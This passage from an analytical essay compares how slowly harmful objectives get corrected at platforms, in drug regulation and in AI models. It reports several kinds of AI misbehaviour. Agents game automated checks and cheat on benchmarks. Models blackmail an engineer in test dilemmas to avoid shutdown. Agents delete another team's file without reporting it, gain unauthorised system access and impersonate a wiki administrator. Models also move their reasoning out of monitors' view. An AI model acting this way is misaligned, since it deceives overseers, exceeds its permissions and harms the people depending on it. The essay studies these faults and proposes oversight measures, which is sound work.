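| The government's concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |

Officials gave up systems that didn't work for them more than twice as often as they gave up systems out of concern for other people's rights. The factors overlap, so the counts don't show which one triggered any particular decision. Outside pressure mattered more once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped at that stage, 17 had attracted critical coverage and 18 had faced a government review or legal challenge. Public bodies have less revenue at stake than Meta or Amazon, so a company with the same doubts might well have carried on.

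### Deaths, strikes, rivals and a pandemic

Some causes, such as a death, don't fit any of these categories. A death can force a decision within days, as Zhao's murder did at DiDi, or change nothing, as when riders died in Shanghai and delivery deadlines kept getting shorter. Zhao's murder was a single event that involved an obvious failure by the company, while the riders died one at a time in traffic, often after breaking a rule themselves.

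Drug withdrawals offer a larger sample. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covers 95 drugs that manufacturers or regulators withdrew at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 took more than two years. The average delay was 4 years when patients died at normal doses and 13 years when they died of an overdose. One possible reason is that a manufacturer can blame the patient for an overdose, much as a platform can blame a rider for running a red light.

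The same researchers, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, then looked at harm of every kind in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016). They searched medical databases, textbooks and regulators' records for the first report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. The median delay from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was 6 years, and half the delays were between 1 and 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years. Doctors noticed problems sooner with newer drugs, but earlier reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals.

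In 71% of the cases, the best evidence before withdrawal was a set of case reports, so waiting for rigorous proof can't fully explain these delays. Other samples give shorter times, and *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* cites a median of about one year. Withdrawal is also the most drastic option, and many of these drugs may have carried warnings first, which would count as partial corrections. Even so, medicine has licences, professional observers and authorities that can order a product off the market. Platforms have had little of that, so it would be surprising if they were generally faster to correct harm.

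Strikes have the weakest record of triggering corrections. Chinese riders stopped work dozens of times in 2019 while their deadlines kept getting shorter. The OSHA results suggest that organised workers help by making publicity effective. This fits what happened in New York, where protesting drivers supplied the reports behind Bloomberg's investigation. Ele.me's 2025 agreement with riders' representatives is better evidence for bargaining than for strikes.

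Competition can encourage a correction or hinder one. JD.com's entry into food delivery may have made Meituan more generous, but rivalry had earlier helped shorten the delivery deadlines. A New Mexico judge let Meta keep autoplay because its competitors could have kept theirs.

Users prompted both OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 and the return of GPT-4o that August. User pressure is therefore a powerful trigger for changing what users dislike, but that is not always what harms them.

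The pandemic helped Amazon's warehouse workers more than any investigation, lawsuit or study, because it gave managers a reason to pause write-ups. Nobody had to persuade them that write-ups were dangerous, so when the emergency eased, no rule, agreement or admission prevented Amazon from resuming discipline. The pause did leave evidence, since it let Amazon's researchers see what happened to injuries without write-ups, which the company had never tried on purpose.

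### Why famous cases mislead

Eleven well-known cases are a poor sample of all harmful objectives, because quiet early fixes are largely missing. Popchanovska and colleagues note that companies usually record engineering fixes and retraining in documents they don't publish. Without Haugen's leak, the public probably wouldn't know that Facebook stopped giving points to "angry" reactions, or what harm led to the change. If companies often correct a target within weeks and tell nobody, the typical delay is shorter than the table suggests.

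The databases also omit harms that nobody has discovered. This omission has the opposite effect, making delays look shorter than they are, because the delays for those harms are still growing. A harm can also drop out of the news, and so out of the databases, without becoming any rarer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted news reports into 14 themes and found that the share of coverage was rising for some, falling for others and intermittent for the rest.

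The sample also overstates the role of journalists and lawyers. Every case in the table became public through reporting, research, court files or a visible disaster, so the table can't show how often companies correct themselves without any of these. A company that has been through a lawsuit looks slower than one that hasn't, because its opponents were able to find the earliest memo about the problem.

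Unfinished cases cause a bias that is easier to calculate. The obvious way to find the average delay is to use only the corrections that have happened:

- the four finished cases: (3 + 5 + 23 + 67) ÷ 4 = 24.5 months

But a case gets into this average only by ending, and short cases end first. The seven others have already lasted 37, 84, 95, 97, 113, 119 and 121 months. Adding them to the finished cases gives a total of 764 months:

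- all eleven, if the seven had ended on 5 December 2026: 764 ÷ 11 ≈ 69 months
- all eleven, if corrections keep coming at the past rate: 764 ÷ 4 = 191 months

The second figure, 69 months, is a minimum, because none of the seven actually ended that day. The third treats the record as 764 months of waiting that produced four corrections, or one every 16 years. It assumes that every case has the same chance of a correction in every month, which is clearly false for a set that includes both a chatbot's tone and a delivery industry's deadlines. With only four corrections, anything from about 75 to 700 months would fit the data. The rule about partial corrections also matters, since measuring only up to YouTube's exception would reduce its delay from 121 months to 26. The figure of 24.5 months is too low for these eleven cases under any rule that leaves some of them unfinished.

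The drug studies have the same problem, because they include only drugs that somebody eventually withdrew. The first reported death from phenobarbital, a sedative, dates from 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985. A 1984 review would have left it out and so found a shorter average delay.

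## Whether the record of platforms applies to AI models

GPT-4o is the only AI model among the eleven cases, and its correction was one of the fastest. An argument with four premises suggests that corrections of later models could take as long as those at Meta or Amazon:

1. Developers train AI models on measurable proxies.
2. These proxies diverge from what people need.
3. The developer gains from the proxy.
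4. Proof of harm comes late and from outside the company.

If all four are true, corrections will be slow unless somebody arranges them in advance. The first two hold for much of today's training. The third fits flattery better than cheating, because cheating annoys paying customers. The fourth is the weakest, because outsiders can test AI models and developers sometimes publish evidence of a fault before it hurts anyone. Developers may still be slow to decide what to do about that evidence. Retraining may also change a model's behaviour too narrowly, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

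### Passing the check without doing the work

Many AI models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In training, an automated check often determines whether the agent succeeded, and the result becomes a reward signal. An agent can pass such a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can write code that recognises a test and prints the expected answer.

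In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how often AI models pass a check without doing the intended task. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but honestly solved only 26.1%. The other 15.4 percentage points, or 37% of the passes, came from cheating, such as looking up a published solution.

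Explicit instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still got some passes by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. They also shifted cheating from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure, much as some of the platforms' partial corrections moved part of the problem elsewhere.

AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

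Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so a gap of a point or two between models means little, but chance can't explain a gap of 60 points. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair.

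Some faults have causes other than a badly chosen proxy. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put AI models into fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the rewards were mostly not the cause. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model probably fell back on patterns from its earliest training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

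Facebook's ranking formula had no such patterns to revert to, so the platform cases are a poor guide to faults caused by gaps in training, though they are a reasonable guide to faults caused by rewards.

### Which faults pay

An agent that fakes its test results delivers broken software to a paying customer, so its developer has much the same reason to correct it as YouTube had to correct clickbait. This is the best reply to the third premise, and it has some support from Gray Swan's test of cheating, in which InternetUA reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places.

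A developer that advertises its test results can still gain when its model cheats. Kouremetis found that cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. He also notes that Anthropic had reported pass rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, without an audit for cheating.

The premise is stronger for flattery, because the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had made people return more often. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest the opposite, however. Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are tricks that steer users against their own interests. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns. If developers mainly fix what costs them money, these scores should improve more slowly than those for reward hacking, but the tracker is too new to show a trend.

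### What outsiders can test and what they miss

Amazon's critics could not repeat its injury studies because Amazon held the data, but anyone who can pay for access to an AI model can test it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents and released models.

Developers also publish evidence of their own failures. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described some of the changes the company had made. It attributed the incidents, and a similar one at the UK's AI Security Institute, to weak operational security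 and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. This contradicts the fourth premise, because the company itself had made the evidence public before the incidents. Despite these warnings, the models still had the faults when they reached real systems.

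OpenAI's record is less reassuring. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. From 26 May, some of their edits appeared under a name that imitated the administrator's by replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one. The public learned of this only around the start of September, although OpenAI seems to have known for many months. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word makes them sound human and obscures other important issues. OpenAI's delay in disclosing what had happened is surely one of those issues.

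Harmful objectives may also become harder to detect. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out while it works. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models now do more of this reasoning internally, without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

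Rare faults are a problem even without hidden reasoning. In an interview with Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans points out that if a billion people use a chatbot every month, a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously bad behaviour would affect a lot of them. If each person ran that risk once, about a million would be affected. A test of 300 conversations would have about a 74% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). A tester would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and would still have to recognise it.

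### Repairs in half an hour

Central control and saved versions made OpenAI's April rollback fast. AI developers can also ask a model the same questions before and after every change, an advantage no warehouse has.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents with Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the result on public benchmarks and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced the faults. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, did less well.

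Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the fixes largely preserved the models' other abilities.

All ten faults already had public benchmarks, whereas none of the tests OpenAI required before its April update measured sycophancy. Faster retraining also shortens only the delay in implementing a fix. At Facebook, the delay came less from changing a ranking weight than from the chief executive's reluctance to lose interactions. Easier repairs might help a little with that reluctance too, since managers have less reason to refuse a fix that leaves the product as capable as before.

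### How far retraining generalises

A retrained model may behave well on the test that exposed the fault and badly elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, not to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame others for crimes in fictional dilemmas.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
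| Good conduct in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in nearly the same situation removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Examples that explained the reasons for good conduct worked much better. The most efficient examples showed the model advising a user who faced the dilemma, even though the model did not face it itself. These examples also produced the best overall result on a broader audit, while training on near-copies of the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on audits of other situations.

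Looking only at the blackmail rate would date the correction too early. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which had the fault, in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, so the better correction took about six months, for a fault known mainly from tests.

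Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The methods address gaps in training, so they leave the first premise largely intact. Lindsey was less optimistic seven months later, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

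The same retraining can have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on those documents. A fix that works on one model may therefore need fresh testing on the next.

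The effects of bad training sometimes spread more easily than those of good training. Evans's team made small changes to training data and got models with broadly awful personalities, including one that added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A developer that removes a bad reward can't assume that this will also remove everything the model learned from it.

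### Old copies and old records

So far, the developer has been able to replace the faulty model. But some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The company can release a corrected version but can't withdraw the copies people already have, so the correction delay for an open model may never end. At most, researchers could measure how many users have moved to the corrected version. According to InternetUA, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test of cheating, though the two worst models were closed.

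Open weights help outsiders find faults. Vaid could look inside the open model Llama-3.1-8B for signs that it was treating cheating as permitted. Nobody outside the developer can do this with a closed model. Users can also retrain their own copies of an open model if they know about the fault and want to fix it.

Closed models can also be hard to retire, because businesses build software around the way a particular model behaves. Suppose an insurer has tested a model on 2,000 claims and adjusted the model's instructions until the error rate is acceptable. A safer replacement may word its answers differently or refuse more requests, so the insurer has to repeat the tests before switching. That is a legitimate reason for a developer to keep an old model available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o for software developers, but doing so also keeps the old fault in use.

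Cheating can also persist outside the model, in records that agents share. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still broke the rules.

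The models were the same throughout, and only the information available to them changed. Restoring an earlier model might therefore not be enough if the old cheats stay in files that agents read. Someone would also have to remove the cheats from those files.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no honest agent warned them, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the study can't show how often cheating spreads among agents at real companies.

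### A three-year warning

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, began a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports from the same lectures that Christiano worries that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

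Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), and the risk over three years at close to 50% if AI companies fail to act (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

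Only three of the eleven objectives were fully corrected within three years of the first evidence: DiDi's growth target, GPT-4o's flattery and Facebook's points for "angry". If Christiano is right, corrections at the platforms' usual pace would mostly come too late, and nobody could make them after a takeover. But the platform cases can't show whether he is right about the risk itself, because people remained in control of all of those systems.

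Others are less alarmed about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considered most of them "pretty well aligned", though he was very worried about later ones. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a tendency to blackmail did not yet pose a catastrophic risk because models were not capable enough.

Ordinary use of AI models also supports a more optimistic argument. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and many people took this as a sign of worse to come. The assistants that followed have mostly been reasonable, which should count as evidence of safety if Bing counted as evidence of danger. This argument is fair, and the low cheating rates of the best models support it. However, Vaid cites research in which models under strong training pressure kept cheating while their written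 reasoning hid the intention. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if training has rewarded models for appearing to behave well.

### Five arrangements to shorten the delay

| Arrangement | Delay it would shorten |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Disclosure, at least to authorities |
| Whistleblower protection | Disclosure |
| Outside auditors | Detection |
| A group of users kept on the old version | Detection of slow harms |
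| A rollback threshold fixed before release | Decision |

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. Reporting deadlines of 15 days or less are much shorter than the 34 months between Facebook's first memo on outrage and the leak. But somebody has to recognise an incident before it can be reported. Agents impersonating a wiki's administrator would probably not meet SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and a month of flattering answers would be hard to report as a single event under either law.

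Earlier reports did not speed up drug withdrawals, so incident reporting alone may not speed up corrections either. It could still help if a regulator has the power to act on the reports.

SB 53 also protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report serious dangers. There is good evidence that insiders shorten the disclosure delay. Frances Haugen's leak and an Amazon employee's testimony both shortened it, though neither led to a dated correction of the objective. Protection matters most when managers know about a fault and want to keep it quiet, so it would not have helped with a fault like the one in April 2025, which OpenAI's managers had underestimated.

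Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so some auditors may start before the standards exist. Audits may lead companies to fix only what the auditors measured, as happened with facial recognition. An audit can also delay a correction, as Amazon's did when it gave managers a reason to cancel the trial of slower work. Vaid's results suggest that auditors should test agents in groups and let the agents see each other's graded work.

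The fourth arrangement would help with harms that take months to develop. After an update, a developer would keep a small, randomly chosen share of users on the old version. Amazon's pause on write-ups had no such comparison group.

AI companies have enough users to detect even rare harms by keeping some users on the old version of a model after an update. Suppose an update raised the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% to 0.08%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1.2 million people in each group, and 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 8 million. Comparing the groups would show that the update caused the increase, which OpenAI's overall figure can't show. The developer would have to choose who keeps the old version, because people who ask to keep it differ from those who don't. It would also have to end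 the comparison if the old version turned out to be the dangerous one. Agents that share files would need separate files for each group, or cheating could spread from one group to the other.

Only the last arrangement directly affects the decision, which took much of the time in several platform cases. Before release, the developer would write down a measure of harm, a limit, and a commitment to restore the earlier version if the measure passes the limit. Suppose the developer samples 10,000 conversations a day and normally finds a serious fault in 30 of them. Chance would rarely push the count above a limit of 50, since the typical variation is about 5 (√30). If an update doubled the rate, the count would have about a 90% chance of passing the limit on the first day.

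The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI completed its rollback about 24 hours after starting it, so a threshold would mainly have shortened the days before the decision. It would also have stopped managers from setting aside their testers' doubts because other metrics looked good, if one of its measures covered flattery. A threshold can't help if the earlier version has the same fault, or if people have already downloaded the new one. A company can also move a limit it set for itself, as Amazon did with its threshold for write-ups. A threshold would be much harder to ignore if an outside auditor or regulator had to agree to any change after release.
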